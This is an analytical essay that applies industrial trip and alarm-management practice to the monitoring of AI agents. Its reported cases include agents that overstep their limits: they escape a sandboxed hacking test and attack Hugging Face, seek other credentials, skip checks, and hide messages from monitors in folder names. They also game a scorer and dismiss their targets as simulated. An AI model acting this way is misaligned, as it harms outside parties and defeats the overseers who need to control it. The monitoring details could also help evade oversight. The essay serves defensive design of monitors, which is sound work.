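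A better example of bypassing gets less attention. An electrical panel in the drillers' cabin controlled the blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal the well. Air pressure inside the panel kept flammable gas out, and if the pressure dropped, a trip cut the panel's power to prevent sparks. But opening the panel's doors also lowered the pressure and set off the trip. The crew then had to clear and restart the panel, so they bypassed the trip. A colleague had told the chief electrician that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet did the same.

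This trip's precursor failed the fourth test, because an open door and a real loss of protection gave the same reading. It is uncertain whether the bypass mattered that night, since the Coast Guard couldn't identify what ignited the gas and also considered the engines and other electrical equipment as possible sources. The Coast Guard's evidence for the inhibited detectors and the bypassed trip is also weaker than it may seem, because it cites testimony from the same day in July for both.

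Users of AI agents already do something similar. Coding agents ask permission before risky commands, and most of these requests interrupt harmless work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that some users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, switched to a mode with no enforced limits. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it can write. One user's settings permanently allowed a command that starts a second agent with its checks turned off.

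Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, began with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 48% of active command-line users had written rules that allowed either any command or any program in a language such as Python. A permission request isn't a trip, because it waits for a person to respond, but the users' motive was much the same as the drillers'.

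### A million runs a day

False trips are a bigger problem for AI monitors than for pressure transmitters because most agents, most of the time, are doing nothing dangerous. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a day, of which 10 are hazardous. Its monitor catches 99% of hazardous runs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises 9.9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The chance that any given alert is real is:

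**9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) = 0.0098**

So about 99 alerts in 100 are false, even though the monitor correctly clears 99.9% of harmless runs. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The false-alert rate affects the share of false alerts far more than the catch rate does, since even a perfect catch rate would add only one true alert every ten days.

| False-alert rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
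|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 9.9 | 91% |

An alert is as likely to be true as false only when the false-alert rate is near 1 in 100,000 runs. If the monitor judges each command separately and a run contains 100 commands, the rate has to be about 1 in 10 million commands.

A second check can remove most false alerts. Suppose the company sends every flagged run to a slower, better monitor, which confirms 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 9.4 true alerts and 10 false ones a day. If the first monitor costs one unit per run and the better one costs 100, using the better one on every run would cost 100 million units a day. Using both in sequence would cost about 1.1 million, because only 1,010 runs reach the second.

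This calculation assumes that the second monitor's errors are independent of the first's. Some harmless runs may trigger both monitors, such as a security team's authorised attack on its own servers, whose commands look exactly like those of a real attack. The table shows the effect if the second monitor always confirms a given share of the first monitor's false alerts and confirms 1% of the rest.

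| False alerts that always fool both | False alerts left each day | Share of remaining alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 48% |
| 1% | 20 | 32% |
| 10% | 109 | 8% |
| 50% | 505 | 2% |

Even a 10% overlap leaves eleven times as many false alerts as no overlap. Shared misses do no extra harm here, because a hazardous run that the first monitor misses never reaches the second. They do cause harm when either monitor can trip the system alone. To find out whether a second check will help, a company should therefore test both monitors on harmless runs that look suspicious, as well as on planted attacks.

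### Rates that AI companies have published

Some of the lowest published false-positive rates come from classifiers that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran such a system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. It flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the version Anthropic described a year earlier. Some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous, so 0.05% is roughly an upper limit on the false-positive rate. At a million requests a day, that rate would still produce 500 flags a day, about 50 times as many false alerts as the example allows if an alert is to have even odds of being real.

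The system has two stages. A probe on the model's activations scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate language model, and the final score is a weighted average of the two. This used 3.5% as much computation as the earlier system. The combination worked better than two language models, apparently because the scores of a probe and a language model were less correlated than those of two language models. But Cunningham and colleagues measured the correlation on attempted attacks, so it is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms. They also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

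An average across all traffic can hide much higher false-trip rates for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the earlier system on two sets of harmless chemistry questions, and the system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the general set and 26% of the harder one. Larger classifiers did better, so the problem may shrink. Until then, chemists would see far more false trips than the average user and would have the most reason to look for a way around the classifier.

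For agents, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the false-positive rate before and after a second check. A language model first quickly decides whether to block a command, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, the same model rereads the same material and reasons about it before making a final decision. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real commands from its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

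| Stage | Harmless commands blocked | Overstepping commands missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick decision, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false positives, but it let through about one in nine of the dangerous commands that the first had caught. If the second monitor in the million-run example performed this well, it would leave 47 false alerts and 8.8 true ones a day, so about one alert in six would be real. That is much better than one in a hundred, but worse than the idealised second check. This may be partly because both stages used the same model and the same information. The miss rates are uncertain because they come from only 52 cases.

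A false-block rate of 0.4% per command can add up over a long task. If false blocks are independent, an agent has a 55% chance of at least one in 200 checked commands. If every block ended the run, more than half of such runs would fail needlessly. Anthropic's system therefore returns the refusal to the agent, which tries another approach. The system brings in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if nobody is there.

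Requiring three blocks in a row before stopping an agent is a little like voting, with the votes spread over time. The votes aren't independent, though, because an agent with an unusual but legitimate task will probably look suspicious on every attempt. The rule also lets an agent that really is misbehaving keep running after its first two blocked attempts.

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex checks only commands that would leave the agent's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The reviewer approved 99.1% of actions that users had approved and caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping.

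OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents has a lower rate than any of these. SecurityBrief reported that in five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. That is at most about 1 alert in 10,000 runs, and perhaps several times fewer, which is close to the rate the example needs. But a monitor can also have a low alert rate because it misses problems. OpenAI said the monitor flagged everything employees had separately reported, but this is a fairly weak test because employees are unlikely to report problems they haven't noticed.

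| Safeguard | What it counts | Share flagged or blocked | Reported misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers, 2026 | Requests | 0.05% | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Commands | 0.4% | 17% of 52 real cases |
| OpenAI's reviewer for Codex | Actions leaving the sandbox | 0.9% | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| OpenAI's internal monitor | Whole runs | At most about 0.01% | No rate given |

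These rates aren't strictly comparable, because a run may contain hundreds of commands and only some of the figures separate false alarms from real ones. But none is close to 1 in 10 million commands. Companies that want their monitors to trip automatically will probably have to accept that most trips are false and limit the disruption each one causes.

### Is it cheap to pause an agent?

False trips may be less disruptive in software than in industrial plants. A stopped reactor can take days to restart, but a program can hold an agent's next command for a minute and then let it through. If a second monitor settles each of the 1,000 false alerts in a minute, the company loses about 17 hours of agent time a day, spread over a million runs, which hardly anyone would notice.

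This answer is right about a pause between two commands when nothing else depends on the agent. Many stops don't fit that description, and machine builders have a vocabulary for the differences. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- **Category 0** cuts the power at once, and the machine coasts or drops to rest.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on long enough to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
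- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0, which cuts the power immediately, or category 1, which uses power to stop the machine and then cuts it. The right category depends on what the machine does after it loses power. A heavy saw blade without power may spin for minutes, while a powered brake could stop it in seconds. A robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding.

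For an agent, revoking its credentials immediately is a category 0 stop. Revoking them after the ten-second grace period described earlier is category 1. Holding the next command while the agent waits, with its memory and permissions intact, is category 2. This pause causes little disruption, but it isn't a strong stop, because the agent still has everything it needs to continue.

An abrupt stop can cause several problems. Suppose the agent clearing out old files is moving 10,000 customer records to an archive, and the company halts it after 6,000. The main database may still point to records that are no longer there. If someone restarts the task from the beginning, the agent may copy the first 6,000 again. Restarting a batch of payments this way could pay some people twice, which would be worse than duplicating records.

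The agent may also have scheduled work that will run without it. If it told the server at 1 a.m. to empty a folder at 3 a.m., halting the agent at 2 a.m. won't save the folder. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors, and the monitor flagged the commands before they ran. Halting Claude slightly later, without clearing the queue, could still have lost the jobs. Agents can also hand parts of a task to other agents, which may keep working after the first one stops.

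A safe state for an agent would therefore need at least the following:

1. No copy of the agent, and no agent it started, is still running.
2. No job it scheduled is waiting to run.
3. Nothing can still use its credentials.
4. Each change it began is either complete or reversed.

Software engineers can make the fourth condition much easier to meet. Databases can group changes into a transaction, so that all of them take effect or none do, and version control keeps the earlier state of every file. An agent confined to such systems can be stopped abruptly with little damage, but emails and bank payments don't have this protection.

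Some agents do work that can't safely stop without a replacement. The engines on Deepwater Horizon could ignite gas, which was a reason to shut them down, but they also powered the thrusters that held the rig over the well. If the rig had drifted, it might have damaged the pipe connecting it to the well. Similarly, if an agent that blocks attacks on a company's network were shut down by a false trip, the network would be undefended until someone or something else took over. Even simple machines can be dangerous to stop. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button for no reason can injure riders.

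False trips can also provoke the behaviour that a monitor is meant to prevent. When an upload to an internal drive failed, one of Anthropic's agents tried to publish the same report on a public website. Another agent hit a login error and began searching for other access keys. A third failed a check before releasing software and tried again with an option that skipped the check. None of these obstacles was a false trip, but an agent intent on finishing its task could respond to a false trip in the same way. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of the reviewer's denials, and they stop it automatically after repeated denials. The cases where it doesn't find an acceptable alternative deserve more study, because they may be the equivalent of accidents during a restart.

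### The price of each stop

How many false trips a company should accept depends on what each one costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for deciding whether a software reviewer should raise a possible bug. They warn that a "slow, noisy, or cumbersome" system will be bypassed, and want to raise only findings for which this quantity is high:

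**P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm**

The same calculation applies to stopping an agent. In the million-run example, P(correct) is about 0.01. Ignoring the cost of checking, a stop is worthwhile if the harm it prevents would cost more than about a hundred times as much as a false stop. If a false pause costs 10 cents, the harm only has to exceed about $10. If wrongly ending a run costs $50 in lost work and repairs, the harm has to exceed about $5,000. Losing a company's backups would probably cost more than that, so either kind of stop could be worthwhile even though about 99% of stops would be mistakes.

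Anthropic made a choice of this kind with Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable public models. Anthropic said it set the model's safety classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, with a much larger margin than in any earlier launch. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. In biology, blocked requests went to a less capable model, which made each false positive less disruptive because the user still got an answer.

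If a single alert were enough to withdraw a whole model, the monitor in the example would trigger a withdrawal about every 86 seconds. To cause only one false withdrawal in ten years, at a million runs a day, it would need a false-alert rate of about 1 in 3.65 billion runs. By the 3/n rule, the company could support that figure only after about 11 billion harmless runs, or 30 years of its traffic, without a false alert. The people who lose the model may also be using it to protect others. Perez recounts that one of the two models Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 had gone to cyber-defenders.

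A trip for the whole model therefore needs a different trip condition, such as the number of alerts in a day. The example's monitor raises about 1,010 alerts on an ordinary day. If the alerts are independent, that number will usually vary by about 30 either way, and a setpoint of 1,200 would almost never trip by chance. However, it would take about 190 hazardous runs beyond the ordinary day's ten to trigger it. False alerts also aren't independent. If thousands of customers install a software update on the same morning, and the monitor flags the update, the count could pass 1,200 with no hazard present.

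A company can make that mistake less disruptive by stopping fewer runs. If most of the extra alerts involve the update, the company could pause only the runs that use it and have someone examine a few of them. The other customers' agents would keep working, and if the alerts turned out to be false, the company would have delayed some installations instead of withdrawing a model.

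## Alarm floods and the people who must respond

When a company pauses runs, someone has to examine them, and Premise 6 holds only if that person can do it well and in time. Process plants have long dealt with this problem because their operators spend their shifts answering alarms.

ISA-18.2, the process industry's main standard on alarm systems, defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response" (quoted in Siemens, 2021). A message that a pump has started on schedule isn't an alarm, even if it comes with a loud sound. Siemens adds that a plant shouldn't have an alarm if the operator doesn't need to respond to it.

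HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* recommends that every alarm have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. The pressure vessel's alarm at 12 bar doesn't leave enough time after a sudden blockage, when the pressure reaches 12 bar in 6 seconds and the trip's setpoint 9 seconds later. Nobody can reliably notice an alarm, find the cause and fix it in 9 seconds, so the alarm offers little protection against this hazard. It is useful if the outlet clogs slowly, because the operator would have half an hour to respond if the pressure rose by a tenth of a bar per minute.

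### How many alarms one person can answer

An operator takes about ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading recover, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021). The target for one operator's console is therefore about one alarm every ten minutes. An alarm flood begins when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five per ten minutes. These benchmarks come from the ISA-18.2 standard and the EEMUA 191 guide.

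The explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales is the standard example of an alarm flood. On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the plant. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The liquid eventually overfilled the flare system and broke a pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

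HSE's investigators found that in the last 11 minutes the two operators had to recognise and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The refinery had marked the great majority of its alarms as high priority, so the markings hardly helped the operators choose between them. The operators dealt with symptoms as they appeared and never traced them to the shut valve.

In 2022 the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, had an alarm flood that lasted nearly 12 hours. Naphtha, a flammable liquid, overflowed from vessel to vessel until it reached a drum meant for fuel gas. Workers drained the drum onto the ground, and the vapour caught fire and killed two of them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) counts 3,712 alarms in 12 hours at a console that normally had one operator.

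| Measure | Benchmark | Toledo, 20 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | 42 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | At least 281 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | 69% |

The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. The refinery had colour-coded this alarm as high priority and relied on the operator's response to it as a safeguard. By the time a board operator radioed the workers outside at 6:17, the console had received about 55 alarms. One operator recalled, "Almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in."

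The most frequent alarm that evening was for high flow into the drum from the unit sending it naphtha. It was probably the best clue anyone had, and at 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve feeding naphtha to that unit stayed open until 7:04, almost 20 minutes after the fire started.

The 1% benchmark can hide a day like this. ISA-18.2 applies the benchmark to at least 30 days of data, and 1% of a month is 7.2 hours, so a refinery could spend most of one shift a month in flood and still meet the target. Toledo's console met it in January and February, and even on the day before the fire. Averages can mislead elsewhere too. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of Esso operators who received three or four hundred alarms on an ordinary day and 8,500 in one 12-hour shift. CSB's *Recommendation Status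 Change Summary* (2025) records that the standard's publisher intends to add targets for single floods.

### A few alarms with a familiar explanation

CSB's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) reports that gas detectors raised 32 alarms in the 17 hours before the fatal release of methyl mercaptan. At about two alarms an hour, an operator could have investigated every one, so the number of alarms wasn't the problem.

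An ice-like plug had blocked the methyl mercaptan pipe, and workers were running hot water over the pipe to clear it. This released small amounts of gas, which some of them thought explained the alarms. They were also used to the smell. People can smell methyl mercaptan at 1/5,000 of the legal exposure limit, so workers smelled it daily without coming to harm.

The warmed liquid needed room to expand, so the day before the release, operators had opened valves between this pipe and a vent line. When the plug cleared, liquid methyl mercaptan ran into the vent line, and high-pressure alarms began to sound at 2:51 a.m. High pressure there was a recurring problem, usually caused by watery condensate, and draining the line had fixed it many times. A worker, probably the shift supervisor, opened the drain valves, and the methyl mercaptan poured out and killed him.

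Condensate was a reasonable guess because it had repeatedly explained the same alarm. But the newly opened valves were a reason to doubt that explanation that night, and the usual response was safe only if condensate was the cause. An operator could have checked by looking at the level in the methyl mercaptan storage tank. CSB found that if this data had been analysed earlier, it might have shown the level dropping continually. If the standard response to an alarm would be deadly under a different diagnosis, the procedure should probably require such a check first.

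Between 3:24 and 3:26, three gas detectors in the building raised alarms. The board operator acknowledged them while concentrating on the rising pressure, and afterwards didn't remember them. Staff in the control room took about 40 minutes to realise how serious the release was. The detectors couldn't show its size because their range ended at 25 parts per million, which was also the alarm level, so a lethal cloud would have given the same reading as a much smaller leak. The alarms also appeared only on the control board, so the operators who ran into the building to help their colleagues had no warning and wore no breathing equipment.

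### Fewer and better alarms

Rationalisation is the engineering term for a systematic review of a plant's alarms. A team starts by writing down what the operator should do about each alarm and how long that takes. If the operator has nothing to do, the team removes the alarm. If the only response is to tell somebody else, the message can go directly to that person.

The team then sets priorities. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends a target of roughly 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. If most alarms have high priority, either the plant is grossly unsafe or the team has assigned the priorities wrongly. But priorities only help operators who have time to look at them. At Toledo, the drum alarm had the right priority, but nobody responded to it for seven minutes.

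The next step is to suppress alarms that add nothing. Suppose the vessel's pressure hovers around 12 bar, crossing the alarm level every few seconds. With a deadband, the alarm clears only when the pressure falls to 11.5 bar, so the operator hears it once. A delay can also prevent repeated alarms by requiring the pressure to stay high for a few seconds before the alarm sounds, but this leaves the operator less time to respond. Logic can also suppress alarms caused by a trip. When a trip shuts the feed valve, the flow, level and temperature downstream may all fall, but the operator needs to hear only about the trip.

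Suppressing alarms by hand is riskier. Many plants let operators "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a set time. As one of Toledo's towers filled with naphtha, a board operator shelved its two high-level alarms, which were correct but were adding to the alarm flood.

Finally, the team looks for alarms that no one can respond to in time. In a briefing note, the Energy Institute (2011) asks whether some alarms prompt an action that the plant should have automated. The response to the vessel's sudden blockage clearly should be automated, which is why the vessel has a trip.

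It is harder to establish how much these remedies achieve. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests applying the proposed changes to the past month's or year's alarms and counting what would be left. The published figures for Toledo allow a rough version of this. In the 75 minutes before the fire, 203 different alarms sounded 765 times, and the six most frequent made up 47% of the total. Removing those six would have left about 54 alarms every ten minutes. Even if each of the 203 had sounded only once, there would have been 27 every ten minutes, almost three times the flood threshold.

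CSB concluded that deadbands and delays would have made the alarm flood more manageable and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha. The first conclusion is surely right, but the second is less certain. Most of the 203 alarms came from real problems at the refinery, so the operators would still have faced a flood. CSB also thought the operators could have coped if the unit had been shut down, or if its contents had been circulated without processing more. It recommended a policy that lets employees stop unsafe work, and wanted them to understand that they are expected to use it.

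According to the CSB, the refinery now measures alarm floods daily and reviews every case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. Only fewer or shorter floods would show that these procedural changes work.

### A thousand alerts a day

The monitor in the million-run example raises about 1,000 alerts a day, nearly all of them false. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 167 hours a day, so the company would need seven reviewers on duty day and night. An article hosted by Emerson, a maker of control systems, gives a looser target of under 288 alarms a day per operator. By that standard, four reviewers at a time might be enough, but they would have less than six minutes for each alert.

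Even seven would be too few, because alerts arrive at irregular intervals. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and varying review times, gives the average wait before anyone opens an alert.

| Reviewers on duty | Average wait | Agents on hold at any moment, if each flagged agent has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Almost 3 hours | About 130 |
| 8 | 6 minutes | 11 |

Seven reviewers are busy 99% of the time, so they almost never catch up after a busy spell, and the eighth adds spare capacity. But suppose a software update triggers 500 extra alerts one morning. Eight reviewers can handle 48 alerts an hour, and 42 normally arrive, so they can clear only six of the extra alerts an hour and the backlog would last more than three days. If the company lets flagged agents keep running in the meantime, the wait adds to the response time as a slow valve does, and an agent can delete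 the backups in seconds.

Even when there are enough reviewers, they may not pay attention. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time. Much the same happened at La Porte, where people had come to assume after years of harmless alarms that an alarm was harmless. Users of coding agents have responded to repeated permission requests by granting permission in advance, and a reviewer under pressure can similarly click "dismiss" without reading the alert.

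The harmless explanation may even come from the agent. When Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people in the AISI test, it frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated. A reviewer reading that reasoning would have recognized the explanation, since many alerts about agents do come from deliberate tests. The check that La Porte lacked would help here too. Before accepting that an attack is a test, the reviewer should look for the test in a schedule the agent can't edit.

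Accuracy on ordinary alerts is a poor measure of a reviewer when nearly all of those alerts are false, so the company should test its reviewers with planted cases, as it does the monitor. Reviewing ten planted cases a day would take 100 minutes. They would also double the number of alerts worth catching, which might help keep reviewers attentive.

Rationalisation applies to agents as well. "Suspicious activity" isn't a useful alert, because it doesn't tell anyone what to do. For the agent that clears out old files, a company might settle on something like this:

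| What the monitor detects | Response | Who acts, and how soon | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command to delete the backups | Block it | Software, at once | The block stays |
| A connection to an unknown address | Hold the agent and check the address | Engineer on duty, within 15 minutes | Software revokes the agent's credentials |
| A bill four times the usual size | Look for a loop | Owner of the task, within an hour | Software pauses the run |
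| One mistyped folder name | None | Nobody | It stays in the log and raises no alert |

The last column matters most at night, when the engineer may be asleep. An alert that needs a response then gives no protection unless the agent is stopped automatically when nobody answers.

Whoever receives the alert also needs the power to act on it. Perez treats the authority to stop a system and the evidence that justifies stopping it as separate parts of the design, and a company can easily give them to different people. If the engineer on duty understands the alert but has to wake a manager before revoking the credentials, the manager's response time adds to the delay.

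### Letting an AI sort the alerts

Few companies would want to pay for 24 review shifts a day to find ten real problems. They could instead use another AI model, the second check described earlier, to close the alerts it considers harmless. Suppose, less optimistically than before, that the model correctly closes 90% of the false alerts and wrongly closes 10% of the real ones. About 109 alerts a day would remain, which would take 18 hours to review, or a little over two shifts. The company would also miss one real problem a day.

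Despite that loss, the volume of alerts makes a strong case for triage, because overloaded reviewers would miss more. Two reviewers on duty around the clock can read 288 alerts a day at ten minutes each. Without triage, if they chose at random, they would never open 71% of the real ones. A model also doesn't get tired, so an extra 500 alerts in a morning needn't make its judgement worse.

Like any monitor, the model that triages alerts may share the agent's blind spots, and it may close an alert about a new kind of failure. An agent trying to hide a harmful command could also cause a flood deliberately by first issuing hundreds of odd but harmless ones. Triage that groups similar alerts and closes them together would then close the important alert with the rest, much as the operator at Toledo shelved the tower alarms.

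Checking a sample of the closed alerts is sensible but slow. In the example, the model closes about 901 alerts a day, one of them real. A person who rereads 2% of them, which takes three hours a day, would find a real one about once every 50 days. Planted cases reveal the model's weaknesses much faster, at least those somebody has thought of.

Some companies might prefer a model that only ranks the alerts and leaves every decision to people. This is safer if the reviewers reach the bottom of the list. If they review only 288 alerts a day, the alerts ranked below those are in effect closed without anyone deciding to close them.

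A better limit on triage is what the agent could do next. If it can change only files that have a version history, someone may have to spend an hour restoring them after a wrongly closed alert, and the model can reasonably close alerts alone. If the agent can send payments or delete the only copy of something, the program should hold it until a person has reviewed the alert, and the company should give that power to few enough agents that a person has time for these reviews.

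## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a flawed program running on a separate machine. The agent has to exploit the flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but it could download software from a package server inside OpenAI's research network, and that server was connected to the internet.

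Agents used the package server in two ways that OpenAI hadn't intended. They left messages on it for one another and made it send requests to the internet for them. The dates in OpenAI's technical report show what people could have noticed and when.

| Date (2026) | What was observable | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent's note on the package server, asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing |
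| Late May | More notes, and internet access that the rules forbade | An internal team | The leaders who handled July's outage didn't know about the notes |
| 27 June | An agent checking the research network for machines that accept connections | A security tool alerted the on-call staff | Traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | An outage of the package server, then signs that an intruder had administrator access | Incident responders | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; testing resumed on 7 July |
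| 8 July | Agents on the internet again, with a new message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July | OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | Unusual use of the package server's credentials | A security tool alerted responders | Began stopping runs 5.5 hours later |
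| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Responders | Blocked the test completely and told Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | Versions of the research model still in use | OpenAI staff | Shut them down, the last on 29 July |

The intrusion began fourteen days after the June alert, and OpenAI did not fully block the test until nine days after that. This was too late to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which had wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from the evaluation group METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They estimated that 1,200 agents had used the July message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the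 attack. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack.

The agents were trying to cheat. They had quickly worked out how to produce the flags but believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. For some tasks, using that flaw was impossible. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

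### Warnings without a setpoint

Premises 2 and 3 are well supported for this hazard. The agents' behaviour produced measurable signs weeks before the harm, and some of OpenAI's instruments detected them. But OpenAI's account describes no trip condition, meaning an event chosen in advance that would have stopped a run. So on 27 June the on-call staff had to decide for themselves whether the activity was bad enough to justify stopping, and they decided that it wasn't.

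They had plenty of information, since their investigation had found that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage were still unaware of the message board, although an internal team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Better communication would have helped, but a trip wouldn't have depended on it, just as a pressure trip works even if nobody on the night shift has heard about the day shift's problems.

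The restart on 7 July was a separate mistake. Responders had repaired a compromised server by closing the known routes and removing the shared credentials, but the agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when earlier agents were using the message board and the unintended internet access, and training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Rebuilding the server erased the messages but did not change the model. The equivalent in a chemical plant would be replacing a burst pipe and restarting the reaction that burst it.

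Another sign was available before the test began. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. An unsolved task is a risk indicator, like a refinery startup, so it would make a poor trip condition. Most companies would remove the impossible tasks or give agents an acceptable way to report that they are stuck. OpenAI now plans to reward its models for reporting that they are stuck.

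### Should hacking stop a hacking test?

There is a good case for the on-call staff's decision. The June alert reported a port sweep, a check of many machines to see which accept connections. Hackers do this routinely, and OpenAI had told these agents to hack. ExploitGym runs in July involved tens of thousands of agents, so a trip on scanning alone might have fired all day. Staff would soon have switched the trip off, with good reason.

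The staff's explanation was also true, unlike the one at La Porte. The sweep came from a hacking test. But that explained only why an agent was scanning, and what it scanned mattered more. An ExploitGym agent's job is to attack one assigned machine, which doesn't include sweeping the research network around it.

A usable trip condition therefore has to depend on where the agent's actions reach. The table below lists four candidates and the number of full days between each one's first appearance and early on 11 July, when Hugging Face's systems first disclosed confidential data. The last column is a judgement, because a real setpoint would need counts from ordinary runs.

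| Possible trip condition | First appearance | Days of warning | Would ordinary hacking tests set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A port sweep | 27 June, when the alert came | About 14 | Very often |
| A message left for another agent | 12 May | 59 | Rarely, but software would have to recognise a message |
| An administrator account that no employee created | 26 June | 14 | Almost never |
| The package server contacting an address that supplies no software | 26 May | 45 | Rarely, if the list of suppliers is complete |

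The messages are harder to detect than they may seem. In May the agents wrote them in files, but in July they put them in folder names, so a check that only read files would have missed the second board. The unauthorised administrator accounts would have made a good trip condition. Responders found one of them on 5 July, nine days after agents had created it, because they were investigating the outage.

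Contact outside the test boundary is probably the best general trip condition, but in this incident the sensor would have had to be on the package server's connection to the internet. A sensor on the agent's own connection would have recorded only traffic to the package server, which OpenAI allowed. Just after midnight on 8 July, the package server contacted a public bug-tracking site, which it had no reason to do when fetching software. The sensor would also have had to be on separate equipment, such as a firewall, because agents had already become administrators of the package server once, and an administrator can usually alter a machine's records.

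Choosing this condition needed little hindsight, though it is fair to object that anyone can pick the right one after the accident. According to OpenAI, the purposes of its original network controls included preventing unauthorised outbound traffic and the use of prohibited destinations. The designers had already identified the hazard and built controls to block it, but they had built nothing to stop the run in response to an attempt to get round those controls.

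Blocking a persistent agent's request has a very different result from stopping its run. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. On 9 July the network controls refused another agent's attempt to reach the internet, and that agent then got out through the package server. A refused request is an ideal precursor in one way, because it comes before any harm. But an agent whose task contains a web link will naturally try to open it, so a trip on every refusal would often be spurious. A request for the package server to fetch an unrelated web page has far fewer innocent explanations.

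There was plenty of time to stop the agents before they harmed an outsider. They first did so at 8:30 a.m. UTC on 9 July, 32 hours after the first outside contact, when one of them ran its own commands inside an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was hosting. They harmed Hugging Face's systems 44 hours later. On 19 July responders took 5.5 hours to begin stopping runs. At that pace, a response to the contact on 8 July would have begun about 27 hours before the break-in at Modal. A false trip would also have done little harm by comparison, since no customer depended on a test run.

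But stopping one run wouldn't have been enough to reach a safe state. On 19 July, agents using a different model found a signing key and software that earlier agents had left on the package server before they were halted, and used them to become administrators again. A full stop would have had to include the shared server and every agent that could read it.

### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

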